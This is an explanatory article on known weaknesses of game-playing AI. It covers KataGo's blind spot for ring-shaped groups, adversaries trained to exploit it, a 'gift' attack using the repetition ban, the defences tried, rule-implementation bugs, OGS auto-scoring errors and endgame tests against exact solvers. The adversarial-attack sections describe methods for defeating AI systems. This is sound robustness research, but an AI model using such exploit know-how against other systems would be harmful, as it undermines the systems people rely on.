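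To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included. This would use more of its capacity, and self-play rarely rewards it. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

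Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that the error comes from a convolutional network combined with a shortage of examples, but he acknowledged that he had no explicit confirmation of the repeated counting. The original poster doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, since KataGo handles such problems correctly when there is no large ring.

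KataGo's input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count them at that stage. Yet its estimate often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. The network may give the marks little weight for a large group, because large groups with few liberties are usually safe in normal play. It may also overrate the ring's eyes. Some eyes that would fail in an open group are real in a closed ring, because the stones on either side of the eye stay connected around the rest of the ring. A network could therefore have learned from good examples that rings tend to live.

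### Positions that differ by a stone or two

If the ring itself causes the error, breaking it should correct KataGo's judgement even when nothing else important changes. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of positions. They opened a ring by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones, changing the colour of one stone, or moving one stone by one point. The changes they chose left the best move, the winner and each group's number of liberties the same. Many KataGo networks still gave very different estimates for the two positions in a pair.

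Tseng and colleagues evaluated such a pair on an 11-by-11 board, using a transformer network they had trained. Black is winning in both positions. The program, using 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning when the ring was closed, but 1.7% when one stone was changed to break the ring. Wu's own edited boards produced the same effect, whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the enclosed group.

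These comparisons are good evidence that closing the ring causes the misjudgement. They rule out a general inability to see that a large, surrounded group is in danger, because the broken ring is just as large and surrounded. They don't establish how the network reaches the wrong answer, because a network that counted liberties twice would make the same error as one that had learned to treat rings as alive.

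A larger set of edited boards could help distinguish between these explanations. If the network counts the same liberties repeatedly, removing a liberty should lower its estimate of the group's safety more in a closed ring than in an open group. The error should also be smaller in a longer ring, because fewer layers remain for the count to go around again. A network that treats every ring as alive would show neither effect.

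Wang and colleagues also examined network 505's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates before its outputs. Each layer produces 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. When they compared a closed ring with a broken one, two or three channels at layer 26 changed across the entire board. The same channels differed between network 505 and network 580, which had trained on ring positions, when both were given the closed ring. As a control, they altered a stone in a ring that was already broken, and those channels did not stand out.

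The activations show an effect of the error, but the researchers caution that layer 26 may not be its root cause, since the two networks start to differ noticeably several layers earlier. A change across the whole board could also mean that these channels encode an overall evaluation of the game, which would shift whenever the network's evaluation of a large group changed. However, the channels still differed, though more faintly, in a pair where the ring was safe on both boards, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. The researchers did not test whether the channels contribute to the mistake, which they could have done by copying the channels' values from the broken ring into the closed one and checking whether the estimate improved.

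### What the transformer ruled out

Wu's account depends partly on convolutions, and he wrote in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. In a transformer, distant parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer, so the network does not have to pass a count from stone to stone. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on its own self-play games. They estimate that it played at the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

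The transformer also misjudged whether ring-shaped groups could be captured. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 search visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and persisted as the program became stronger.

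The failure therefore does not require convolutions, although they may make it more likely. A smaller convolutional network trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. The transformer could also have learned to count without checking for repeats, because this simpler method works in almost every game it plays. The shortage of rings in self-play now looks like the more important half of Wu's account. It would explain why he found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero.

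### Training on ring positions

If the problem is a shortage of examples, adding examples should help. In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with rings already on the board. He spent hours making contrasting versions by hand, giving the same group different numbers of liberties or eyes. He later added shapes found by online players, and the share of games rose to a few tenths of a percent.

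By May 2023, KataGo had improved enough that the original adversary won none of 400 games against a network with 1,600 visits, and only 5.9% of its games against the same network without search. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the improved networks for another 1,155 V100 days. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 with 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the example game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the old network 505 fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so retraining had partly replaced its old attacks with new ones.

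Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later KataGo networks and two further defences. The table gives the share of games their adversaries won, along with the 2023 result:

| Defence | Network under attack | Adversary's method | Adversary's wins, by the defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play | KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 |
| Ring positions in self-play | KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a nearly fixed interior | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
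| Ring positions in self-play | KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 |
| Ring and gift positions in self-play | KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | Final defender | Ring with a small interior | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | Final defender | Long ring among loose stones | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
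| Transformer instead of convolutions | The transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 |

Training KataGo on examples of an attack protects it against that attack. Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network, and by May 2024 the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 V100 days of further training to produce the adversary with the larger ring. Pelrine copied its method by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

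For the nine-round defence, the researchers trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could win again or had used up its allotted computation. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Each new version of KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries if it searched at least a little, but it rarely won every game. The final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than network 505 in ordinary play at 4,096 visits.

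Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 V100 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the nine defenders, so there was little chance to build up a wide range of examples. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person would see these variations as the same trick, and anyone who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against the others. The network's protection carried over less easily, which suggests that it had learned to handle particular kinds of ring but not a general way to judge them.

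Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a complete defence is possible. Attacks on the trained networks needed more computation for each gain in win rate, and some that worked at 512 visits failed at 4,096. Training on a much larger and more varied set of rings might teach the networks the general rule.

### A gift that the ban on repetition makes costly

The gift attack uses the rule against repeating a position and involves no ring, so it is the closest of these failures to an error about the rules themselves.

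In an example position, three points lie in a row, with a white stone in the middle and both ends empty. Black's stones enclose one end and White's enclose the other. White plays at Black's end, leaving the two white stones with a single liberty at the opposite end. Black plays there and captures both. White could take back the one black stone by playing in the middle again, but Tromp-Taylor rules forbid this because it would restore the board to its position before White added the second stone. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that capturing the two white stones brings one of its dead groups back to life.

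The recapture would be legal under the other repetition rule used in KataGo's training. That rule also considers whose turn it is, and it was White's turn before the gift but would be Black's after the recapture. KataGo's inputs mark illegal repetitions only in the current position, so the forbidden recapture isn't marked until two moves after the gift, when White can no longer undo the gift.

Failing to account for the ban on repetition can't fully explain KataGo's mistake, because the gift would gain KataGo nothing even if the recapture were legal, as Tseng and colleagues point out. The ban makes a pointless exchange disastrous. KataGo may have failed to account for the ban, the revival of the dead group, or both, and the win rates don't show which.

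The attack is also easier to stop than the ring attack. Its success rate dropped sharply once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits, because the danger is only a few moves ahead. Pelrine could beat KataGo without search this way, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### The position since 2024

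The May 2024 network is the newest KataGo network in these tests, but KataGo's strongest network is now a transformer. The failure of the 2024 transformer suggests that a new design may not be enough, but it is weak evidence about KataGo's current transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs for the equivalent of 563 V100 days without any ring positions, while the May 2024 KataGo network had trained for the equivalent of about 41,500 V100 days, and its training had included ring positions for well over a year.

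三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, discussed the weakness on a livestream in August 2026. Ke said that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game. They play confusing moves, the program follows along, and it gradually collapses, even with a nine-stone head start. He called this exploiting a bug that researchers had found by playing a very weak program against a strong one, and said that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

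His description closely matches the ring attack and Pelrine's nine-stone win, but the report doesn't mention rings or name a current program that has lost this way. No one can check the claim about AlphaGo, because it no longer plays. To find out whether today's KataGo is still vulnerable, researchers would have to train a new adversary against it, because the 2023 and 2024 networks both lost to new attacks after becoming nearly immune to the old ones.

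## Japanese rules, rare positions and automatic scoring on Go servers

A player who captures a ring of stones wins those stones under any rule set. In some rarer positions, the rules determine which stones are alive, and Japanese rules are the hardest to put into code. KataGo's first public implementation of Japanese rules contained a flaw, and its networks learned from games that included the flaw. Go servers also use KataGo to mark dead stones after games between people, and a good forecast of best play can still give the wrong answer for that task.

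### Why Japanese rules are hard to program

Players can lose points by capturing dead stones under Japanese rules, so they settle disputes over a group by hypothetical play. They work out what would happen if one side attacked the group, then score the board as it stood before the hypothetical moves. Wu had ruled out this method for KataGo's training.

Hypothetical play also has its own ko rule, under which a player must pass for a particular ko before retaking it, so a threat elsewhere doesn't help. KataGo's rules page describes the underlying idea as treating each position as independent of the rest of the board.

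Seki causes further trouble because a program must recognise one before it can leave its empty points out of the count. The 1989 Japanese rules identify seki by their neutral points. According to OGS's comparison of rule sets, a neutral point cancels the territory of adjacent groups under Japanese and Korean rules, but not under the others it lists. In one of Wu's test positions, White wins by half a point under Chinese rules but Black wins by 1½ points under Japanese rules, because a seki contains a point that only one side can fill.

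Bill Spight wrote in *KataGo planned rules* that seki had been so hard to formalise that the 1989 rules introduced a new concept, the "anti-seki", without defining it clearly. Robert Jasiek, another rules specialist, has written an exact version of those rules that keeps hypothetical play. Wu admired it but didn't know how to compute it fast enough for self-play.

### Two cleanup phases

Under territory scoring, KataGo instead uses real moves, played in two cleanup phases after the passes. Each phase normally ends with two more passes.

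The first phase changes only the ko rule. When a player takes a ko, the code marks the capturing stone as blocked, and the opponent can't retake it until they have used a whole turn to remove the mark. A ko threat doesn't help, because the mark is still there after the other player answers. A player also may not take the same ko twice in one phase if the whole board is the same both times.

The second phase clears the marks, keeps the new ko rule and gives players a point per move, so they can capture dead stones without losing points. The code then adds up each player's surrounded empty points, captured stones and second-phase moves. The first version of the rules, published by KataGo, also gives the test for seki. With the Japanese setting, empty points count only in regions that contain no neutral points and no group with a single liberty. The second condition covers sekis that depend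 on kos. The test works only after the players have filled the ordinary neutral points and captured the dead stones, which they have an incentive to do.

A single phase with both changes would cause what Go players call a pass fight. If the new ko rule made a defensive move necessary, that move would lose a point before the passes and nothing afterwards. The first player to pass also moves first in the cleanup, so both players would use up ko threats to avoid passing second. With two phases, the defensive move still loses a point in the first one, so the players gain nothing by fighting over who passes first. Wu tested this with a position in which White has many large ko threats. White must still defend, which turns a half-point win into a half-point loss.

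### Bent four in the corner

The best-known special ruling concerns a position called bent four in the corner. In one example, White has stones on the three leftmost points of the top edge. The next point along the edge is empty, and so is the point just below the corner. Seven black stones enclose these five points, and White surrounds the black stones.

Black can't move here. If Black plays on either empty point, White plays on the other and captures the whole black group. White, however, can start a ko at any time:

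1. White plays below the corner, leaving the black group with one liberty.
2. Black captures the four white stones by playing on the fourth edge point.
3. White plays on the second edge point.
4. Black plays in the corner.
5. White captures that stone by playing below the corner again.

Black must make a threat elsewhere before retaking the ko by playing in the corner. If Black fails to retake it, White plays on the third edge point and captures the group.

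Since only White can start the ko, White can defend against Black's ko threats first. Under Japanese rules, the black group counts as dead without White having to do this. Under area scoring, White has to remove the threats, and some can't be removed. In a seki, for instance, Black can threaten White's group by playing on a shared liberty, and White can't prevent this in advance without losing that group. The black group in the corner can therefore survive under area scoring even though it is dead under Japanese rules.

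In KataGo's cleanup, both players leave the corner alone during the first phase, because White would lose points by playing there and Black would lose the group. In the second phase, White plays the five-move sequence. The stone that takes the ko is now blocked. If Black makes a threat, White answers it and the block remains. Black has to spend a turn removing the block, and White uses the next turn to capture everything. The corner then counts as follows:

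| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Empty points | 9 | 0 |
| Captured stones | 9 | 4 |
| Moves in the second phase | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **22** | **6** |

White gains a net 16 points. Two people who agreed the group was dead would get the same result, because White would have seven captured stones and nine empty points. Without the point for each move, White would score two points less, having played two more stones than Black.

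The code gives the intended result under both area and territory scoring, but the network doesn't always predict it. Wu built a test position that combines a bent four with a seki that supplies a threat. White wins easily under territory scoring. Wu reported in *KataGo rules bug* that Black can win under area scoring, but that KataGo's network had trouble with the position. Bent fours probably die in most area-scoring games too, since White can usually remove the threats. A network that always treated the shape as dead would then rarely be wrong in training.

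### Remaining differences from Japanese rules

KataGo's rules still differ from Japanese rules in a few positions, including one called "three points without capturing". Under the traditional ruling, Black got three points without having to play the position out. Under the modern rules it is a seki, and Black must accept two points or get none. KataGo's cleanup usually gives Black three points without a special ruling, and Spight considers the traditional answer correct.

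Wu expected a different mismatch to be the most common in real games. It involves dead stones that depend on two kos, in positions where the second ko doesn't exist until the cleanup begins. The player who should own the area may then need an extra defensive move. Wu also listed "molasses ko", a rare arrangement of kos that is stable in normal play but collapses during the cleanup.

Jasiek objected that the extra phases created more complications than they solved and that the resulting rules weren't Japanese in style. Wu answered with a list of position types, including bent four and several kinds of ko, where he thought the outcome matched what Japanese players expect. Wu was aiming for this practical agreement, and his list is better evidence for it than for calling the rules Japanese.

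Scoring can also go wrong in an unusual position because the network mispredicts what the code will do. When Wu published his draft in November 2019, networks in test runs had already learned the basics of territory scoring. They had more trouble with the ban on counting territory in seki and with seki points that only one side can fill. Wu had no confidence that the network would encounter the "three points without capturing" position often enough to learn its value. The release notes for KataGo 1.3 warned that some sekis and double kos "may still confuse it a little".

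People found errors in the code by studying the draft. A week after Wu published it, a forum user called Matti posted a corner position where the black stones are dead in normal play, but the block on retaking a ko could save them in the cleanup. Wu proposed a change. After more such examples, he decided in December to accept the remaining mismatches.

### Double ko death

Another flaw, involving double ko death, went unnoticed for about a year. In this position, a doomed group is involved in two kos. If its owner takes one, the opponent takes the other, so the group never escapes. Under Japanese rules, the opponent should be able to count the stones as dead without playing another move.

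Wu described the flaw on 29 December 2020 in the forum thread *KataGo rules bug*. His example has three dead black stones in a corner, inside a living white group. In the first cleanup phase, Black takes one ko and White takes the other, which leaves both capturing stones blocked. Black then uses a turn to unblock White's stone so that Black can retake that ko. White needs to unblock Black's stone in return.

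The code didn't allow this, because a player could unblock a stone only if capturing it at that moment would be an ordinary ko capture, and White's capture here would take three stones at once. White could still capture them, but would then have played two stones to Black's one in a phase that gives no points for moves. White would lose one point for a group that was already dead.

Wu's correction lets a player unblock any marked single stone that has only one liberty, so White can unblock Black's stone. Each side retakes a ko, and the board returns to its starting position. Black can't repeat the cycle, because the rules forbid taking the same ko twice from the same position. Both players pass, and in the second phase White captures the three stones without losing a point.

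The notes for KataGo 1.8.0 say that new networks would still have to learn the correction gradually. The current rules page warns that networks trained before or in early 2021 may misjudge these positions even in the corrected program.

Before any retraining, Wu tested the correction with an existing network. He altered the program by hand so that it suggested the right moves for White. Given enough search, KataGo then correctly evaluated the double ko death and a related position involving three linked kos. The old network had probably given those moves too little probability, since self-play under the old code had never allowed White's reply.

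The old network had learned accurately from games in which White could lose a point in this position, but the correction made that training out of date. The rule settings in its input didn't indicate the change, because they were set to "territory scoring" both before and after it. Wu could fix the code by rewriting one condition, but only further training would change the network's knowledge, which was spread through its estimates of good moves and likely results. That training may have been slow, because a single point in a rare position seldom decides a game.

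### Misread groups that players found

Go players have also found errors unrelated to the cleanup code. One player recalled an unusual seki that had reportedly defeated Lee Changho, a leading Korean professional. Before about January 2021, KataGo rated the group as dead until the players had filled all the neutral points. Newer networks recognised the seki sooner. KataGo had recently started a new training run, which is a simpler explanation for the improvement than the double ko correction made around the same time. Nothing links that correction to the seki.

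The same player found a game between two copies of KataGo in which Black missed a chance to kill a large white group. KataGo estimated that White was 30 to 50 points ahead, even after Black's winning line had begun. Its estimate favored Black only when the player had played the line out to the end. The player had checked many variations without a computer, and thought the problem was difficult but that a professional could solve it.

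In both cases the network could evaluate the final position but not predict it. These are errors in reading life and death, so they would matter under Chinese rules too. They show that a program this strong can misread a group that people can solve, but not how often this happens, because nobody reports the groups it reads correctly.

### How servers propose dead stones

A server has to score games that stop while dead stones are still on the board. Carta explains in *A static method for computing the score of a Go game* that playing programs usually do this by continuing the game until they have captured the dead stones and filled the neutral points. This method can fail, and errors in automatic scoring predate neural networks. The web page *Gnugo scoring bug* gives a professional game from 1934 that Black won by 7 points (6 or 8 in some records), while GNU Go's quick estimate was a win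 by 1.5.

OGS began using KataGo for scoring in May 2021. After both players pass, the server proposes which stones are dead, and in a game between people either player can change the marks before accepting the result. According to *Use KataGo for Scoring*, the thread that proposed the change, the server did not let humans correct the marks in games against bots, because players would have used corrections to cheat. A wrong mark could therefore decide a game against a bot.

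The obvious source for these marks is the ownership prediction, KataGo's forecast of who will hold each point if play continues. A forecast needs a player to move next, but a finished game has no next player. A later post in *Use KataGo for Scoring* recommends several precautions:

- Set a minimum confidence for each point, or average the confidence over a connected group, and test the limit on complicated sekis.
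- Run the analysis twice, once with each player to move. If an area changes owner, treat it as unsettled.
- Let the players' passes override a hidden weakness, as long as the area is clearly enclosed and no dead stones lie near the weak spot.

The post also warns that KataGo's ownership and score estimates don't always agree. Another user had seen them differ by 1.5 points in fairly normal positions. To score a game under Japanese rules, KataGo itself searches for the komi that would give both players equal winning chances, running a short analysis for each value it tries. According to the post, this is somewhat more accurate than reading the network's estimate of the lead.

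In *AI based score estimation and auto-scoring is now live*, an OGS moderator gave an example of an unsettled area. Both players had passed and took a lone white stone to be dead. KataGo rated the white stone as dead if Black moved next, and four black stones as dead if White did. The moderator proposed that the server treat an unsettled area as neutral if it touches settled stones of both colours. Otherwise the area would go to the side with more unsettled stones in it, in this case Black.

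The rule fails when the surrounding stones are safe. A lone black stone inside a safe white wall may have a way to live, which makes it the only unsettled stone there. The rule then gives the area to Black, although the moderator conceded that both players probably think the stone is dead. KataGo's forecast can be correct whichever side moves first without showing what the players believed when they passed.

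### Errors in the server's method

One reported bug came from a mismatch between rule sets. In *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, Wu explained that KataGo was analysing the game under rules that count every uncaptured stone as alive, so answering a pass with a pass could lose the game, even though the players would have removed the dead stones. He suggested that the server skip its analysis of any move that follows a pass, and planned a setting that stops passes from ending the game during analysis. KataGo's answer was correct under the rules it was using, though they were the wrong ones for this game, whereas in the early-pass games the network's answer was wrong under the rules the researchers had chosen.

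Beginners often cause a different problem by passing before they have closed their borders. In *A compendium of OGS's terrible scoring system confusing beginners*, one user defended the server's handling of such a game, arguing that no program could score it accurately because Black could win easily by moving next in the bottom right and White could probably win by defending there. Another user replied that the game was technically finished because both players had passed. Both points are fair, and a better network wouldn't resolve the disagreement. OGS has since added warnings about points that players still need to close before scoring.

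The same difficulty can arise when the borders look closed. In a human-bot game discussed in the original proposal, the accepted result was a Black win by 17.5 points, but KataGo predicted a White win by about 13. Its estimate changed by 29 points depending on who moved next, apparently because White could still invade a corner. KataGo may well have been right about the invasion, but White had not played it.

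Some OGS users object strongly to this kind of help. In *Autoscore is still overriding players’ skill level*, a player describes a game in which the server's marks revealed a weakness that neither side had noticed. The opponent was well ahead, so they accepted the score. In other reported cases, the server marked stones as dead because of a tactic several moves long that neither player had found. One critic complained that a player must beat the automatic scoring as well as the opponent.

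This complaint is less clear-cut under Japanese rules. If the players dispute a group's status, hypothetical best play decides it, so a group they both misjudged might be dead. But players normally end the game by agreement, and a group that both believe to be alive is never disputed. If a scoring program marks that group as dead, it gives them a stronger player's opinion that neither asked for. The marking can also reveal where to move if the game resumes.

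The first version of the tool also gave such hints during play. Users in the launch thread showed that its estimates pointed to good moves, and OGS quickly restored the older estimator for players in unfinished games. The new tool also wrongly gave Black a lead of 250 to 350 points on an empty board. The most likely cause is the way the server converted ownership estimates into a score. If it counted every point that leaned slightly towards Black as a full point for Black, the small advantage of moving first would give Black most of the board.

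Other faults don't come from a neural network. One bug leaves enclosed territory unmarked, and a user dates it to roughly August 2020, several months before OGS introduced KataGo scoring. In another case, someone had apparently used a manual tool to mark points inside White's territory as neutral. OGS later removed that tool.

A server may score a seki wrongly even when KataGo correctly predicts that both groups survive. A participant in *Score Estimate vs Result* was fairly sure that the server used KataGo's ownership estimate only to mark stones as alive or dead. If so, the code that counts territory would not receive the information that the groups are in seki, and it could award points that Japanese rules exclude. *Open source territory scoring with seki detection* describes a separate program that looks for sekis by analysing eyes. It generally treats unsettled groups as alive, and even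 a dead stone can affect its result by occupying a point that a group needs for an eye. In 2024, OGS adopted Wu's algorithms for finding neutral points, including those that players haven't marked.

### Cases that may be network errors

In *Current autoscore failures (2025)*, a user began collecting the failures that remained after the 2024 changes. In one, the server marks a group with a single liberty as alive about half the time, though the user considers it certainly dead. The answer for the same board could vary because the network is uncertain, because its estimate falls just above or below a cutoff, or because of the choice of who moves next. The published example doesn't distinguish between these causes.

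In another case, the server marked a seki that neither player had expected. The site's score estimator showed no seki there, whichever side moved first, and the user wondered whether the two tools ran different networks. A third case involved a lone black stone beside a weak white wall. The user called it clearly dead, since White could kill it by moving first and Black had chosen to pass. Another player thought Black could extend the stone and cause a beginner real trouble, and so didn't count the server's mark as a failure.

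To identify a network error, someone would have to save the raw ownership predictions with each side to move and compare them with careful play from the same position. The thread collects only failures, so it can't give an error rate. The user who started it thinks automatic scoring on OGS is now better than human scoring.

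## Endgame play measured against exact solutions

Researchers can measure how often a program errs, instead of collecting failures, if they have a fixed set of positions and the correct answer to each. Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta has tested Go and chess programs this way, using endgames that a computer can solve exactly. The group's talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, describes this as a way to beat strong programs fairly, without tricks.

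*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) cites the board game awari, which Romein and Bal solved in 2002. The solution showed that two leading awari programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### Adding up independent regions

Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, but late in a game, safe stones often divide the remaining contested points into separate regions. A move in one region then has no effect on the others, and the final score is the sum of the scores in all of them. A program can therefore analyse each region separately and combine the results. (The theory covers only play that must come to an end, so it doesn't handle ko fights.)

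One simple region is a corridor, a row of empty points with safe black stones along both sides and at the far end, and safe white stones at the entrance. If Black plays on the first point, Black closes the corridor and keeps the points behind that stone as territory. If White plays there, the corridor becomes one point shorter. A corridor with one point left is worth nothing to either player.

Suppose two corridors remain, one with three points and one with two, and White moves first under territory scoring:

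| White enters | Corridors left | Black's reply | Black's final territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three-point corridor | Two points and two points | Closes one; White then enters the other | 1 |
| The two-point corridor | Three points and one point | Closes the three-point corridor | 2 |

White should enter the longer corridor. The other move costs a point, which is enough to turn a half-point win into a half-point loss.

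In *Analyzing KataGo*, her thesis on the same experiments, Husna (2024) writes the value of a region as {positions Black can move to | positions White can move to}. The two-point corridor is {1 | {0 | 0}}, meaning that Black can secure one point or White can reduce the corridor to a neutral point. The three-point corridor is {2 | {1 | {0 | 0}}}.

Averages give a rough guide to the size of a move. The two-point corridor is worth half a point on average, halfway between 1 and 0, so either player gains half a point by moving there. The three-point corridor is worth 1¼, halfway between 2 and ½, so a move there gains ¾. Moves in the four-point and five-point corridors gain ⅞ and 15/16.

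The differences soon become tiny but can still decide a game. If corridors of two, three, four and five points are all open and White moves first, White must enter the five-point corridor to hold Black to six points. Entering the four-point corridor instead gives Black seven, although the average gains from the two moves differ by only 1/16 of a point.

The exact solver ranks moves by incentive, a finer measure than averages that compares the region before and after a move. If one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others, the solver plays it without looking further ahead. Sometimes two incentives can't be compared because the better move depends on the rest of the board. The solver then searches through the best candidates.

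### The puzzles and the program settings

Husna and Müller started with 22 puzzles from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. They also used modified versions with the same endgame values but clearer walls, because the solver has to prove that the stones between regions are safe. The solver then examines every sequence of moves within a region, including several moves in a row by one player, since the opponent may be playing elsewhere. It can solve puzzles that take more than 60 moves to play out.

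The researchers got 126 more positions by having the solver play out nine of the modified puzzles perfectly. Another 371 came from C.11, a full-sized puzzle with 29 regions. The researchers made simpler versions of it by turning some regions into settled territory, then played those out too.

The researchers ran KataGo under Japanese rules and adjusted komi for each position to keep White's winning margin at half a point. They compared a strong network, with 18 blocks of layers, to a much weaker one with six. Each network chose a move both without search and with 100 visits, and the researchers averaged five runs.

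| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfectly played games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Versions of C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

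Each percentage is the share of moves that were correct. Most of the original and modified puzzles have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the larger sets often have four to ten. Positions from perfectly played games also become easier as the regions fill up. The larger sets are less informative than their size suggests, because many positions come from the same game or share the same regions.

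The strong network with 100 visits made no mistakes in small endgames and only a few in large ones. The weak network without search sometimes failed even when only three points on the board were still undecided.

KataGo also played matches against the solver, taking White in positions that White could win. It won 109 of 120 games (90.8%) from the perfectly played set and all 333 from the versions of C.11. The conference paper gives KataGo's search as 500 visits in these matches, while the thesis and the talk give 100. The solver won all 120 games when it played White. KataGo's win rate of 90.8% is lower than its 98.3% accuracy on single moves because one mistake can lose a game. A player with a 98.3% chance of playing each move correctly would keep the win through five or six difficult moves about 90% of the time.

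### What KataGo got wrong

KataGo often preferred a simple capture to a slightly larger move elsewhere. It also had trouble with long corridors, where several moves have nearly the same value. Husna and Müller conclude that the network hasn't learned the correct relative values of these moves.

More search didn't reliably help. The researchers doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. With 22 puzzles in a set, one changed answer moves the result by 4.5 percentage points, so the decline could involve very few puzzles. Still, if the search were close to solving the puzzles, making it a thousand times larger should have improved the results much more.

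In puzzle C.3, the strong network gave the only winning move a probability of about 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. KataGo never found the winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30–34%, although White wins under perfect play.

KataGo made the opposite error on the modified C.11 puzzle. White has four winning moves, and KataGo began choosing one of them after about 1,600 visits, but switched to a losing move with more search. It gave high estimates to both the winning and the losing moves, so extra visits didn't help it distinguish them.

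The study's success rates cover only the choice of move. In these two puzzles, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was also wrong, but the researchers didn't test its score or ownership predictions. Its predicted score may have been only very slightly off, because a one-point difference changes the winner. In the early-pass games, by contrast, the network's predicted score was wrong by more than 200 points.

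KataGo also made choices that didn't lower its score but suggest imprecise knowledge. In versions of C.11 where one incentive was the best, the strong network with 100 visits always chose a move that led to the best possible score, but it chose a move with the best incentive only 73.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that KataGo looks for any winning move and doesn't learn small differences in strength. On another board, the same preference could lose a point.

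### Solved endgames in chess

Exact tests are easier in chess, where captures reduce the number of pieces. Databases called tablebases give the result of every position with seven pieces or fewer. Go has no equivalent, because the board fills up as the game goes on.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. They covered every position in nine types of three- and four-piece endgame, except those where the choice of move couldn't affect the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so choosing a slower win didn't count as a mistake.

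The test included 20.6 million four-piece positions. Haque (2021), in a thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, added about 831,000 positions from a harder endgame, in which a king, queen and rook face a king and queen. These were a random sample of about 1% of that endgame. The error rates were:

| Network and positions | No search | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
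| Weak network, four pieces | 10% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Strong network, four pieces | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
| Strong network, five pieces | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.028% |

A simulation is one pass through the search tree. The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak network made with 1,600 simulations, so it had learned a great deal from training. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made 89 mistakes in the four-piece positions.

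Haque also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate, either in a win or in the loss that follows a wrong move. Without search, the network made more mistakes in groups with fewer positions, even when checkmate was close. This fits the idea that networks learn rare situations poorly, but she counted positions in the tablebase, not in the training games. Search corrected most of the mistakes when checkmate was near, however rare the positions were.

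The two networks' outputs could also disagree. In one position, the policy network rated a drawing move slightly above a winning one, but the value estimates clearly favoured the win, and a few simulations corrected the choice. In another, the policy network favoured the winning move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose wrongly. The program settled on the winning move only after about 2,700 simulations, when the search went deep enough to reach positions where both pawns had become queens and the win was obvious.

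A long search depends mainly on the value estimates, so it can make the choice worse if the estimates after a bad move are consistently too high. In one five-piece position, the program was right for the first 36 simulations, wrong until about 80,000, and then right again. A half-point difference in Go may be harder for a search to confirm, because the difference may not show until most regions are filled.

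*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish, a chess program with a smaller network and a different kind of search. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela Chess Zero. Imperfect endgame judgement is therefore not unique to AlphaZero's design. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the four sets tested.

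### Which positions the tests cover

Testing against exact solutions gives an error rate for a defined set of positions. A trained adversary can't provide one, because its win rate depends on how well it steers the game towards positions its opponent handles badly. However, the error rate applies only to the set tested. KataGo's strong network with 100 visits scored from 73.6% to 99.7% across Husna and Müller's four sets, none of which is a random sample of endgames from real play.

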